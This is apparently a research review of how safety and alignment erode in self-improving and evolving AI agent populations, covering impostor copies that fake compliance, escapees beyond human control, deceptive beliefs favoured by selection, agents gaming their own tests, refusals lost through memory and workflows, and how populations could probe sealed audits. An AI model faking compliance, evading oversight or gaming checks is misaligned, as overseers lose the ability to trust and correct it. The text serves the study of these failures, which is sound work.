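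If agents cannot identify one another, they cannot single out a free-rider. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three language models write strategies for games that set a player's own interest against the group's. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. In one game, every contribution doubles in value and the group divides it equally, so a player gets back half of its own contribution in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues then let 512 simulated users copy the model and attitude of higher-scoring users. In the larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and left everyone worse off. Players also could not refuse a partner, so the result does not isolate the effect of anonymity.

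Designers could use selective trade in real agent systems, either by letting agents choose their partners or by restricting who may work with whom. This would work only if the agents needed one another. Chassang accepts that populations cannot discipline themselves if production becomes heavily concentrated, though many separate agents could still run on a few companies' models. Chassang also recommends training agents to recognise misbehaviour in others, keep the evidence and report it to humans or other agents. Reporting to humans who can act on the evidence would be a form of external oversight.

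### Good conduct as insurance

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a model in which humans restore AI systems that fail. A *lineage* in this model is a family of AI copies that share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can disable them all. If humans prefer to restore copies that have served them, good conduct slows a lineage's growth in normal times but protects it when it might otherwise disappear.

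A companion paper, *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), gives a simpler example of why insurance can beat faster short-term growth. In each round, every copy must choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. Only the copies that finished the task reproduce in 80% of rounds, and only those that obeyed the rule reproduce in the other 20%. A copy that always pursues the task has the best individual chance of reproducing, 80%, but if every copy does so, the lineage dies out in the first round that rewards the rule. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies pursue the task and 20% obey the rule, even though an average copy then has only a 68% chance of reproducing.

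In Lo and Zhao's model, a failure happens in a fraction $p$ of rounds, and serving humans costs a copy a fraction $c$ of its resources. Humans restore a copy that served them with probability $a$, the *targeting accuracy*, and a self-directed copy with probability $1-a$. The lineage's own capacity for restoring copies is $h$ times that of humans. If humans offer restoration but no other reward, the fastest-growing lineage spends this share of its activity on serving them:

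$$f=\frac{p}{c}-(1-p)\,\frac{1-a}{2a-1}-(1-p)\,\frac{h}{2a-1},$$

where $a$ is above one half and $f$ stays between 0 and 1. The term $p/c$ is the value of the insurance. The subtractions account for the help that self-directed copies get by mistake and for the repairs that the lineage can make itself.

Suppose failures occur in 2% of rounds and service uses 10% of a copy's resources. If humans never misjudge a copy and the lineage cannot restore itself, $f$ is 20%. It falls to about 15% if humans judge copies with 95% accuracy, to 8% at 90%, and to zero at 85.5% or below. Autonomy also lowers $f$. Even with perfect accuracy, service disappears once the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as humans can.

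Insurance is therefore a weak motive if failures are rare, and a steady reward in normal times is a stronger one. At 95% accuracy, a reward worth about 11% of a copy's normal resources makes up for what the copy loses by serving, and full-time service becomes the fastest way to grow. The reward must go mainly to the copies that earned it. If AI services make humanity richer and humans then support all AI systems more generously, lineages that contributed nothing benefit just as much.

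Lo and Zhao describe several ways the arrangement can break down. A lineage may get more protection from a given sacrifice through self-repair than through service, and selection then switches abruptly to self-repair. A growing AI population can also outgrow a fixed human capacity to help. If a lineage starts with $h$ at 0.05 and the population grows fivefold, each copy's share of human help shrinks by the same factor, and $h$ rises to 0.25. In the example above, that is enough to end all service, even though the technology has not changed.

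Humans may also stop checking AI behaviour, because checking takes effort and people who don't check may enjoy the same benefits. In the model, people who check then multiply more slowly than people who don't, and eventually disappear. This is doubtful as a forecast, because it treats checking as an inherited trait, and societies can pay for shared services through taxes. Lo and Zhao acknowledge leaving out such institutions. The free-rider problem is still real, since somebody has to fund the evaluators.

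Partial alignment may also not be enough. If self-directed activity harms humans as much as service helps them, and human population growth is otherwise negligible, humans can survive alongside a very large AI population only if more than half of all AI activity is service. The insurance in the example supports at most 20%. In the model, a lineage that depends entirely on human repairs still cannot drive humans to extinction, because its own failures become more damaging as humans decline, but a lineage with enough capacity to repair itself can. In 52% of 1,000 simulations of such a case, which differed only in the timing of failures, AI service reached the level needed for lasting human growth within ten human generations.

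### Penalties, tests and appearances

While humans still decide which AI systems may run, they can also penalise bad conduct by limiting a system's growth. Lo and Zhao compare four kinds of copy under such a penalty. Self-directed copies ignore human wishes. Compliant copies serve humans at a cost of 10% of their growth. Impostors pay 15% to look compliant, and escapees pay 20% to operate beyond human control. Evaluators misjudge one in ten of the self-directed and compliant copies, but impostors and escapees always avoid the penalty. Growth rates, relative to a self-directed copy without any penalty, are then:

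| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Impostor | Escapee | Grows fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Impostor |

Compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A heavier penalty hurts honest copies that evaluators wrongly accuse, while impostors never incur it. Better evaluation helps more than harsher punishment. If evaluators halve their error rate from one in ten to one in twenty, compliance wins at any penalty above 11%. But if impostors get better at faking and their loss from faking falls from 15% to 11%, no penalty lets compliance win at the original error rate.

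The upper limit depends heavily on the assumption that impostors always pass. If evaluators caught impostors as often as they wrongly accused compliant copies, the penalty would hurt both equally, and compliance would win because it is less burdensome. So a heavy penalty is dangerous mainly where impostors can fake compliance more reliably than honest agents can demonstrate it.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reaches a related result for systems that design their own successors while humans decide which ones get computing power. If fooling the human evaluators adds to the benefit of real ability, selection favours both. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, which would remove the reward for fooling evaluators. However, the number of tokens in Pilgrim and colleagues'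 market was also an objective criterion, and selecting for it still ruined the agents' accuracy.

Another option is to keep changing the test. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, April 2026) represents populations of AI models as collections of beliefs in a simulation. Each belief has a score on an alignment test and a true value to the world, and models with higher scores leave more descendants. A belief is *deceptive* if it scores well but does harm, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Even if scores and true values have a correlation of 0.8, about 10% of beliefs are deceptive before selection begins. If scores and true values are unrelated, 25% are deceptive at first, and selection raised that share to about 35% in the simulation.

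Eicher then tried some remedies. Retargeting the test at common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself, and the models' average true value fell slightly. Steadily improving the evaluators, so that scores tracked true value more closely, cut the proportion of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered the models' test scores. Using changing tests, better evaluators and mutation together cut that proportion by 8.7 points, raised true value and left test scores about the same.

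Eicher concludes that no single remedy is enough, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Better evaluators alone reduced deception. They also lowered scores, but this is not obviously bad, since stricter evaluation normally produces lower scores. Eicher also did not test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear whether the successful combination needed mutation. The finding does agree with Lo and Zhao's model on one important point: evaluators who judge true conduct more accurately can reverse the advantage of deception.

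### After human control ends

Even if penalties produce a population of mostly compliant copies, they stop mattering once humans lose control over which systems run. Growth then depends again on whatever humans still reward. If the behavior that spreads fastest under the new conditions still exists anywhere in the population, it eventually takes over, however rare it was at first.

The change can be quick. If humans restore copies without regard to conduct and service reduces growth by 5%, the ratio of compliant to self-directed copies falls by 5% in each normal round. After fifty rounds, which Lo and Zhao treat as roughly one human generation, the ratio is about 8% of its starting value. In other cases they simulated, selection was weak and the change took 12 to 45 human generations. One of those populations still devoted at least 87% of its activity to service at the end of the first generation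 but was heading toward 20%, so an early inspection would have given a misleadingly good impression.

A single agent that keeps learning can lose its alignment in the same way. Brennan and colleagues model an agent that learns from human rewards when to put a rule before its task, and later trains in a setting that rewards only the task. The more it has learned from humans, the more task-only training it takes to reverse the lesson, but the agent can start violating the rule long before the reversal is complete. The lesson is easier to reverse in an agent with limited memory. Designers can make a rule permanent by building it in as a strict prohibition, but then, like a frozen anchor, the rule cannot adapt if it turns out to be wrong.

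### Where the advantage comes from

In all of these models, good conduct lasts only if it brings an agent growth that badly behaved agents cannot get. Good initial values may delay the decline in conduct, but they cannot replace that advantage. In the farming game, the advantage comes from other agents, so it requires no human help after the start. But the rules that provide it are part of the agents' constitutions, which keep changing, so the rules can weaken along with the promises they protect. In Lo and Zhao's model, the advantage comes from humans. Changes within the AI population cannot remove the humans' standards, but they can make human support less important, and the humans may stop checking.

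Humans could not solve the farming game just by rewarding generous farms. To make sharing half its beer worthwhile for a farm at 95% accuracy, they would have to return about 53% of each generous farm's output, which is more than the half they receive. Even with perfect accuracy, they would have to return everything they receive. Rewards make sense only if humans gain more from a service than the agent gives up to provide it. That may well be true of medical research or software repair, but not of beer that both sides value equally. Where agents simply hand over resources, only pressure from other agents or control over their growth can sustain the transfer.

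The other differences come mostly from what the models assume about detection and change. Chassang's enforcers can resist a selfish farm because they recognise it, while Ely and Szentes's buyers fail because they miss small deviations. In Lo and Zhao's model, the value of human help depends on the same ability, which they express as a single accuracy for offences of any size. If small offences are harder to detect, as seems likely, their thresholds are too optimistic for agents that become selfish gradually.

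Both Chassang and Lo and Zhao also assume that a habit spreads when the agents that have it multiply. Real agents can pick up a habit by reading about it. Some did so on a shared message board during the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an AI platform, when OpenAI's test agents recruited one another. As far as the reports show, they did not make full copies of themselves. Refusing to trade with a misbehaving agent would not stop others from learning its methods. To contain habits that spread this way, designers would have to restrict what agents read from one another as well as whom they work with.

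## What closed self-improvement loops have done to safety in experiments

Researchers have also let real language models learn from their own output, and in most published tests the models' measured safety fell. Wang and colleagues say their results confirm that isolated societies lose their alignment. But nearly all the loops tested so far also rewarded agents for finishing tasks and gave no weight to safety, which could cause the same decline without isolation.

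### Two loops over twenty rounds

Wang and colleagues built two groups of agents on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one group, a questioner writes questions, a solver learns from them by reinforcement learning, and the solver's results train the questioner. This design follows Dr. Zero, a framework for search agents that improve without training data. In the other group, agents learn through a shared memory. Each round, one agent discusses a topic with all the others, and a summary of the discussion goes into the memory.

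Both groups ran for twenty rounds, during which they took two tests. The first used 50 harmful requests and an attack called GCG, which searches for extra text that will make a model comply. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether each attack had worked, and the answers received a harmfulness score from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm). The second test, TruthfulQA, uses 817 questions on subjects such as health and law to check whether a model picks true answers over false ones.

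In the questioner and solver group, attacks succeeded more often as the rounds went on. The harmfulness score rose from 3.6 to 4.1, and truthfulness fell. The shared-memory group lost its resistance to attack more slowly, but its truthfulness fell more steeply. Wang and colleagues suggest that the summaries passed on and reinforced factual mistakes.

The starting score of 3.6 means the attack already drew quite harmful answers before the agents had learned anything, so the experiment shows an already weak defence declining further. The sample of 50 requests is also small. If about half the attacks succeed, the measured rate is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, although a steady trend over twenty rounds is better evidence than any single round. More seriously, Wang and colleagues report no run of the same loops with outside correction, so the results cannot show that isolation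 caused the decline.

### Changes to weights, memory, tools and workflows

Shao and colleagues tested a wider range of systems, including Absolute Zero, in which a model sets itself coding problems and earns rewards for those it can learn from, while a Python interpreter checks its answers. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models this way for 200 steps and gave them 400 harmful requests after every ten steps. The share of safe responses drifted down throughout, even though the training data the models generated contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

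Some of these were base models, which have not had the usual refusal training. Liu and colleagues started from models that had, and found that their safety training eroded, as described earlier. Most of the loss came in the first 200 of 500 steps, and refusal rates then levelled off at around 70–75%.

The largest drop came from memory alone. SE-Agent, running on the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds distilling lessons from software repairs. It refused 159 of 160 requests for malicious code (99.4%) before those rounds, and 87 (54.4%) with the lessons in its prompt. Successful attacks rose from one to 33. The other 40 requests ended in neither a refusal nor a success, so the fall in refusals overstates the rise in harm. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself brought refusals back up to 66.9%. Deleting the lessons should undo the damage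 completely because the weights never changed, but there is no such easy remedy for Absolute Zero, whose training does change the weights.

SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer, updates its weights by practising on tasks that concentrate on its recent failures. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided. Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, puts the rise in its unsafe completion rate at 39.5% to 55.3%.

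Shao and colleagues tested tool-making by giving agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and led the agent to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive. The second called for the same tool in a riskier setting, such as an archive with a file path crafted to reach the computer's password file. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, and the worst model reached 76%. Some agents had written a faulty tool, while others had written a sound one and used it carelessly. This is good evidence that agents save and reuse insecure code, but it doesn't show that safety declined, because there is no matching rate for agents that tackle the second task from scratch.

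The workflow result may have a very simple explanation. AFlow spent twenty iterations improving a coding workflow, and refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow generates three solutions and picks one, and Shao and colleagues noticed that it tended to pick the more detailed solution even when that was the more harmful one. A refusal contains no solution at all, so it would probably lose to any attempt that complied. If each attempt refuses independently 36.3% of the time, all three refuse only

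$$0.363^3\approx 4.8\%$$

of the time, which is close to the observed rate. Real attempts by one model are not independent, so the match may be partly luck. Still, a system can lose most of its refusals because of how it combines answers, while the model inside it stays exactly as willing to refuse as before.

### Learning from harmless work

The same pattern appeared in more capable models. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect memories from harmless tasks on websites and in simulated homes, then gave them harmful tasks. Compliance with harmful tasks rose in all 21 comparisons, which covered seven models on three benchmarks. On a set of harmful browser tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

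They also checked whether longer prompts alone could explain the rise. When the agents learned during use, GPT-4o's rate on the browser tasks reached 51%. When instructions of the same length replaced the agents' memories, the rate was 38%, almost the same as at the start. Most of the effect therefore came from what the memories contained. The memories described how to complete tasks but never when to stop, and agents that retrieved more of them behaved less safely. Wang and colleagues report no such control for their shared memory.

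Part of the rise comes from greater competence. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which memories had turned a safe outcome into an unsafe one. In the household tests, 18–39% of these cases, depending on the model, arose mainly because the memories helped the agent format its commands correctly. Without them, the agent had failed at the harmful task rather than refused it. The improvement makes the agent more dangerous but does not mean that it has lost any values.

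*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could revise their own instructions, memory procedures or tools with copies that could not. The agents worked as personal assistants and ran on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. Simulated users told them whether they had completed each task, but the agents never saw their safety scores. The self-revising agents completed 47.2% of the final test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the fixed copies, and failed on safety in 43.9% of them. One had written a tool that removed private details only when asked.

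The fixed copies had no safety failures in those 720 tests, but this contrast is misleading because the search procedure looked for tasks on which only the revised agent behaved unsafely. A fairer comparison covers every task the search tried. In 3,435 attempts each, the revised agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and the fixed copies 833 times (24%). Only the revised agent failed on 514 tasks, and only the fixed copy failed on 242. Even this gap may be wider than in ordinary use, since the search kept rewriting tasks to make the revised agents fail. The effect is probably real, but much smaller than the difference in the 720 tests.

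### Loops that reward safety

The clearest contrary result comes from a loop with safety as its goal. In the method of Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, one model plays both attacker and defender. As attacker, it rewrites a harmful request to get past its own defences. As defender, it answers the rewritten request. A separate language model gives the answer a score $s$ from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance), and the two roles earn

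$$r_{\text{attack}}=\frac{s-1}{4},\qquad r_{\text{defence}}=\frac{5-s}{4}.$$

The rewards always add up to 1, so one role gains whatever the other loses. The system also stores its failures and returns to them later, which helps keep it from forgetting old weaknesses.

Training reduced the success rates of six kinds of attack against Qwen2.5-7B from between 39% and 95% to at most 3%. The success rate of GCG, the attack Wang and colleagues used on their two groups, fell from 85.2% to 1.7%. Learning from self-made data can therefore greatly strengthen safety. But the loop trained only on harmful requests, and a model that refused everything would earn the full defence reward, so the result does not show that an agent can stay safe while learning another skill.

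Liu and colleagues came closer to testing that. They took loops that train mathematical and coding ability and added a penalty from a safety reward model, a program trained beforehand to recognise harmful answers. The penalty slowed the decline in safety but didn't stop it, and the models gained less ability. Holding the refusal features close to their original state worked better and kept refusals above 95%. One possible reason the penalty had a weak effect is that a model practising mathematics rarely has reason to write anything harmful, so there is little to penalise. The attacker and defender, by contrast, deal with a harmful request in every round.

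Zhao and colleagues found something similar with memory. They added 50 harmful tasks to an agent's experience and controlled which of its responses to them it could remember. Remembering that it had carried out the tasks made the agent less safe. When it remembered refusing them instead, most of the rise in unsafe behaviour was prevented, but the agent did worse on harmless tasks, probably because refusals, like shortcuts, can spread to situations where they do not belong.

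### Isolation or a reward that ignores safety

Hardly any of these loops were sealed off from the world:

| Loop | What came from outside | Did feedback score safety? | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioner and solver | Possibly search results | No | Harmfulness under attack rose from 3.6 to 4.1 |
| Shared memory | None described | No | Attacks succeeded more often |
| Absolute Zero | Results of running code | No | Safe responses declined |
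| SE-Agent | Software repair tasks | No | Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| SEAgent | Responses of the software it operated | No | Unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% |
| Memories of harmless tasks | Tasks, websites and simulated homes | No | Harmful compliance rose in 21 of 21 comparisons |
| Personal assistants | Feedback from simulated users | No | Failures were 32%, against 24% for fixed copies |
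| Attacker and defender | Harmful goals and a safety judge | Yes | GCG success fell from 85.2% to 1.7% |

Wang and colleagues define isolation in terms of information about human safety standards, so a system can have other outside contact and still be isolated. Absolute Zero is isolated in this sense even though a Python interpreter checks its answers, because the interpreter provides no such information. It is less clear whether Wang and colleagues' own first loop was isolated. It uses Dr. Zero, a design for search agents, and they do not say whether their version retrieved real documents, which could contain plenty of information about what people consider harmful.

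A defender of the isolation argument could reasonably say that the personal assistants were isolated too, since their users commented only on whether the work was finished. But then "isolated" means almost the same as "rewarded without regard to safety", and no experiment could tell the two apart. The two clearly differ in a loop that receives nothing new after it starts but whose rewards depend partly on a safety standard installed beforehand. Liu and colleagues' safety penalty is such a case if the reward model counts as part of the system. The penalty reduced the loss of safety but didn't prevent it, so the result gives some support to both explanations.

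On balance, the evidence points more towards the reward as the cause. Outside feedback on finished work alone did not keep agents safe, and sometimes it made them less safe. In one of Shao and colleagues' simulations, a customer service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It learned that refunds earn good ratings, and its safety collapsed by round 60. Training can also weaken safety outside a closed loop. Das and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can have this effect, and people choose the data in ordinary fine-tuning.

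Outside material can also be dangerous itself. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most careful model refused only 7.28% of the time. When explicitly told to check for safety, it refused 69.0% of the time, so it could spot many of the problems but usually did not look for them unprompted.

How far these results apply to today's strongest systems depends on which part of the system changes. The evidence on memory, instructions and tools includes large commercial models, and the effect persists in them but varies from model to model. In the final SEABench tests, the revised agents failed on safety 61% of the time with Kimi K2.5 and 30% with GPT 5.6 Luna. A model that is careful in one setting may also not be careful in another. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate of harmful compliance on the browser tasks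 but the highest in the simulated homes, both before and after it gathered memories.

The evidence on retraining weights is much narrower. It comes from models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, except for one with 70 billion, which also became less safe after training on tasks it had generated. Larger models may generalise their refusals better, which would slow the loss of safety, or they may find more ways to earn rewards unsafely. Nobody has published a test that shows which of these happens in a frontier model that retrains itself.

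### An experiment that could separate the causes

Jiang leaves open whether a loop can preserve a safety property when no human input reaches its goals, feedback, updates or actions. The answer would show whether full autonomy is compatible with safety or inherently conflicts with it. Jiang observes that even safety-oriented loops tend to rely on a teacher fixed in advance, so loops in which the agent supplies all its own feedback remain untested.

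A direct test would run four versions of the same loop from the same well-aligned model. Two would be sealed after the start. In the other two, people would keep adding documents for the agents to read, including records of what owners allow and forbid. Within each pair, one version would earn rewards only for finished tasks, and the other would also earn them for meeting a safety standard installed at the start. The two explanations predict different results:

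| Version of the loop | Safety if isolation causes the loss | Safety if the reward causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed, rewards tasks only | Falls | Falls |
| Sealed, rewards tasks and safety | Falls | Holds |
| New documents, rewards tasks only | Holds | Falls |
| New documents, rewards tasks and safety | Holds | Holds |

The second and third rows settle the question, but existing experiments have barely tested them. All four versions should receive the same number of harmful requests, so that the safety reward can have an effect. A fifth version, retrained on random samples of its own output with no reward, would test the sampling argument directly. If it also stopped refusing harmful requests, rewards could not be the whole explanation.

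Jiang's standards for attributing a gain to self-improvement would also suit this test. Each loop needs a comparison with a model that does not evolve but gets the same computing budget, and the final safety test must never feed back into training. That test should include harmless requests too, because a loop could otherwise succeed by refusing everything. Detecting a fall in refusals from 95% to 90% takes about 430 harmful requests per version. However many requests it uses, the test would also need several training runs per version, because all the answers from one run come from the same trained model.

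The test should also separate familiar dangers from new ones. Like a frozen anchor, a built-in standard might indefinitely keep agents from writing malware but fail to cover a tool they invented in round 500. People would have to judge such new cases after the run, without telling the agents. If safety held on the familiar requests and failed on the new ones, the reward would explain most of the decline measured so far, and isolation would still limit how long a built-in standard can last.

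## Whether a system can judge its own changes

A built-in safety standard protects a population only if something applies it correctly to every change. In many self-improving systems, the agent writes the tests that apply the standard. This saves a lot of labour, since people can't write new tests for every edit. But a test and the change it checks can contain the same mistake. If a coding agent wrongly treats loosening any folder's permissions as allowed, it will not write a test that checks for this.

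### Passing their own tests

In experiments from July 2026, Guo and colleagues measured how far scores on self-written tests can differ from real performance. They had language models write programs that play Atari video games. Each run started with a weak program and a first set of tests. Over ten rounds, the model read the code and the test results, then submitted new versions of both the program and the tests. Guo and colleagues scored the final program in hidden games and never showed the model these scores. The hidden games had slightly altered conditions. In some, for instance, the game could repeat the previous move whatever the program chose.

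In all 35 combinations of seven models and five games, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but 15 of the programs played worse than random. GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest passed all its tests and scored zero in the hidden games. Six of the 15 were Pong programs that lost 21–0. They were only slightly worse than random play, which loses by an average of 20.7 points, but they still scored at least 0.83 on the models' own tests.

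Some models never found a good program, while others found one and then made it worse with later edits. The second failure is worse for a system that is supposed to keep improving. In one run of the game Breakout, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, yet it passed nearly all of its own tests throughout.

Stricter rules for the tests did not solve the problem. One rule let a model change its tests only by strengthening them, and another required each new program to beat a trivial opponent. In Breakout, four of six models did worse on average under either rule than under no rule. A model can add many demanding tests for situations that rarely occur in the real game, and a program can beat a trivial opponent while playing much worse than the version it replaces.

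### The sealed audit

Guo and colleagues' remedy is the sealed audit introduced earlier, which they call SEAL. The model still writes and uses its own tests, but they no longer decide what the system keeps. When the model submits a candidate, the audit runs both the candidate and the current program on hidden cases. These cases differ from the ones in the model's tests and from the ones in the final evaluation. If $b$ is the current program's average score and $c$ is the candidate's, the audit accepts the candidate when

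$$c\ge b-\max(\delta_{\min},\,\rho|b|).$$

The two constants $\delta_{\min}$ and $\rho$ allow for noise, so the audit blocks only clear regressions. After a rejection, the system restores the old program and its old tests. The model receives only the verdict, not the cases, scores or margin.

Small permitted losses can add up, as they can in the safety tests discussed earlier. If each update is allowed to lose up to 5% of the previous version's score, ten updates could remove 40% of the original score.

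In Breakout, the sealed audit beat the unprotected loop for all six models. The table gives average scores over three runs. The human reference score is 30.5.

| Model | No protection | Tests may only get stricter | Sealed audit | Audit with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
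| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

The last column comes from a version of the audit that showed the model its scores. This lowered the average across the six models from 21.5 to 15.4, probably because the models then optimized for the scores. Much of the drop comes from Doubao, whose sealed runs varied enormously. Without Doubao, the average falls from 18.8 to 15.9, so the case for hiding the scores is plausible but not strong.

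One agent learns very little about the hidden cases from ten accept-or-reject answers. But a population of 1,000 agents that each submitted one candidate per round and pooled what they learned would have 10,000 answers after ten rounds. Guo and colleagues tested single agents, so nobody knows how long an audit with fixed cases would stay useful against a population.

In three other games, the audit improved the final score in nine of twelve comparisons and made no difference in two. An audit can only keep good programs that the system has already found, and both ties were in Pong, where the programs lost every point with or without the audit.

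The audit can also keep the wrong candidate. In a longer Breakout run, it accepted one that raised the system's score on the hidden cases from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered its score in the final evaluation from 17.6 to 13.8. The audit then rejected all 19 later candidates, which left the system at the lower level.

That error came from testing on a limited sample, but *The Self-Improvement Problem* describes drift that can occur even if the test makes no errors. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks and a time limit of one minute. The first version of an agent solves two tasks within the limit and could solve the other eight given an hour. Each update brings one of the slow tasks within the limit but makes the agent unable to solve another slow task at all. After four updates, each accurately measured by the gate, the benchmark score has risen from two to six, but the number of tasks the agent can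 solve at all has fallen from ten to six. Occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, though nobody has worked out how fast the drift could grow if agents adapted to the schedule.

### A gate made only of the agent's own tests

The table makes secrecy and outside control look more effective than they are, because the conditions did not all have the same number of proposals. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller Breakout comparison with four models and an equal number of proposals in each condition. It included a purely internal gate, which judged candidates only by the model's own tests. Like the sealed audit, this gate restored the previous program and tests after a rejection.

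| | No gate | Internal gate | Sealed audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average final score | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Average loss from best to final version | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The internal gate achieved about four fifths of the sealed audit's improvement, and for DeepSeek it did slightly better than the audit (16.4 against 16.2). All three conditions reached similar peaks. The unprotected loop then discarded its best programs, while the other two mostly kept theirs, which requires no outside information.

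Guo and colleagues conclude that reliable self-improvement needs at least one acceptance signal outside the agent's control. The smaller comparison doesn't support a claim that strong, but the main experiment gives it more support. Among the five models that finished the main experiment with the internal gate, the average was 9.6, against 9.8 with no protection and 21.6 with the sealed audit. The unequal numbers of proposals may explain part of the difference, but with so few runs it is hard to tell. The safest conclusion is that an internal gate can prevent a lot of damage and a sealed audit usually prevents somewhat more.

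### What visible evidence can decide

Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a gate inside the system might fail. A gate can reject a change that does no harm, with probability $\alpha$, or accept one that makes the system worse, with probability $\beta$. Let $P_+$ be the distribution of everything the agent can see when the change is harmless, and $P_-$ the distribution when the change is a regression. Their *total variation distance*, written $\mathrm{TV}$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. If the gate accepts whenever the evidence falls in some set $A$, then

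$$\alpha+\beta=\bigl[1-P_+(A)\bigr]+P_-(A)=1-\bigl[P_+(A)-P_-(A)\bigr]\ge 1-\mathrm{TV}.$$

Suppose the only visible evidence is one test, which harmless changes pass 95% of the time and regressions pass 75% of the time. The distance is the difference between these pass rates, 0.2, so the two error rates must add up to at least 80%. A gate that accepts changes that pass and rejects those that fail will wrongly reject 5% of harmless changes and wrongly accept 75% of regressions. A stricter gate can accept fewer regressions by rejecting more harmless changes, but at least one of the two error rates will still be 40% or higher.

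The bound doesn't show that the distance is small in real systems, and Guo and colleagues did not measure that distance. They also say the bound does not make their audit the only remedy or the smallest one. The same arithmetic applies to a sealed audit, which helps only if its hidden cases separate good changes from bad ones better than the visible evidence does.

More internal evidence can also increase the distance. Ten tests like the one above, with independent errors, would raise it to about 0.67, and the two error rates could then add up to as little as 0.33. But if all ten tests rest on the same misunderstanding, they pass and fail together, and the distance stays at 0.2. Similarly, Lu proves that a majority vote among repeated checks becomes very reliable if the checks err independently and each one is right more often than not. Repeated calls to the same learned judge may meet neither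 condition, so their agreement is poor evidence that the judge is right.

*From Trajectories to Evidence* (2026) gives a possible example of shared errors. One model wrote research proposals and code, and separate sessions of the same model checked them. With up to three rounds of repair, the number of proposals that passed the check rose from 11 of 15 to all 15. The completeness of the code rose from 92% to 97%, but the measure of how well the code matched its proposal rose only from 50% to 52%. The checks helped fill in missing parts but did little to make the code do what the proposal called for. The sample is small, but this pattern is what one would expect if the writer and checker misread a proposal in the same way.

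### Checking by inspection

An internal judge can do better if it examines the result directly. In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide an agent into an Actor that carries out a task and an Evaluator that inspects the result with tools. If the task is to make a budget, for example, a weak Evaluator might confirm that the workbook has the right column headings, while a better one opens the cells and checks that the expenses add up.

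The Actor and the Evaluator can each change their instructions and skills, while the model's weights stay fixed. In each round, the current Actor and a proposed new one attempt the task. The current Evaluator and a proposed new one then inspect the same results, and a reviewer with fixed instructions compares their reports twice, in opposite orders. The new Evaluator takes over only if the reviewer prefers its report both times. The new Actor takes over only if its new attempt wins. If the system goes back to an earlier answer, that doesn't count in the new Actor's favor.

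On 600 office tasks in the AutomationBench benchmark, the method completed 37.0%, compared with 33.7% for the best rival that also had no external feedback. A single attempt by the same model completed 22.3%. Using the starting Evaluator to pick the best of six attempts raised this to 31.2%, so 8.9 of the 14.7 percentage points gained came from making several attempts and choosing among them. The method's result fell to 34.3% when the Evaluator could only read records of what the Actor had done, and to 35.4% when it could inspect but not change its methods.

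A search that used the real benchmark scores reached 42.6%. This result gives only a rough estimate of what outside feedback would add, because that search also used a different method for proposing changes.

The method rejected 89.3% of the changes to the Actor that made results worse, which is a good rate for an internal gate, but about 22% of the changes it accepted also made results worse, excluding ties. In one finance task, the Evaluator mistook a file's date for the transaction date and chose a failing answer. Such mistakes had little time to build up because each run lasted three rounds and the agent returned to its original instructions before the next task, but a population that kept its changes would carry them forward.

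"Without external feedback" here means without benchmark scores or reference answers. The Evaluator could still see what had happened in the application, but it could not change the task's requirements, its permissions or the rules for accepting updates. In the terms used earlier, the loop had environment feedback and a fixed standard. The result shows that a system can improve how it checks its work against given requirements, but not whether it could be trusted to write them.

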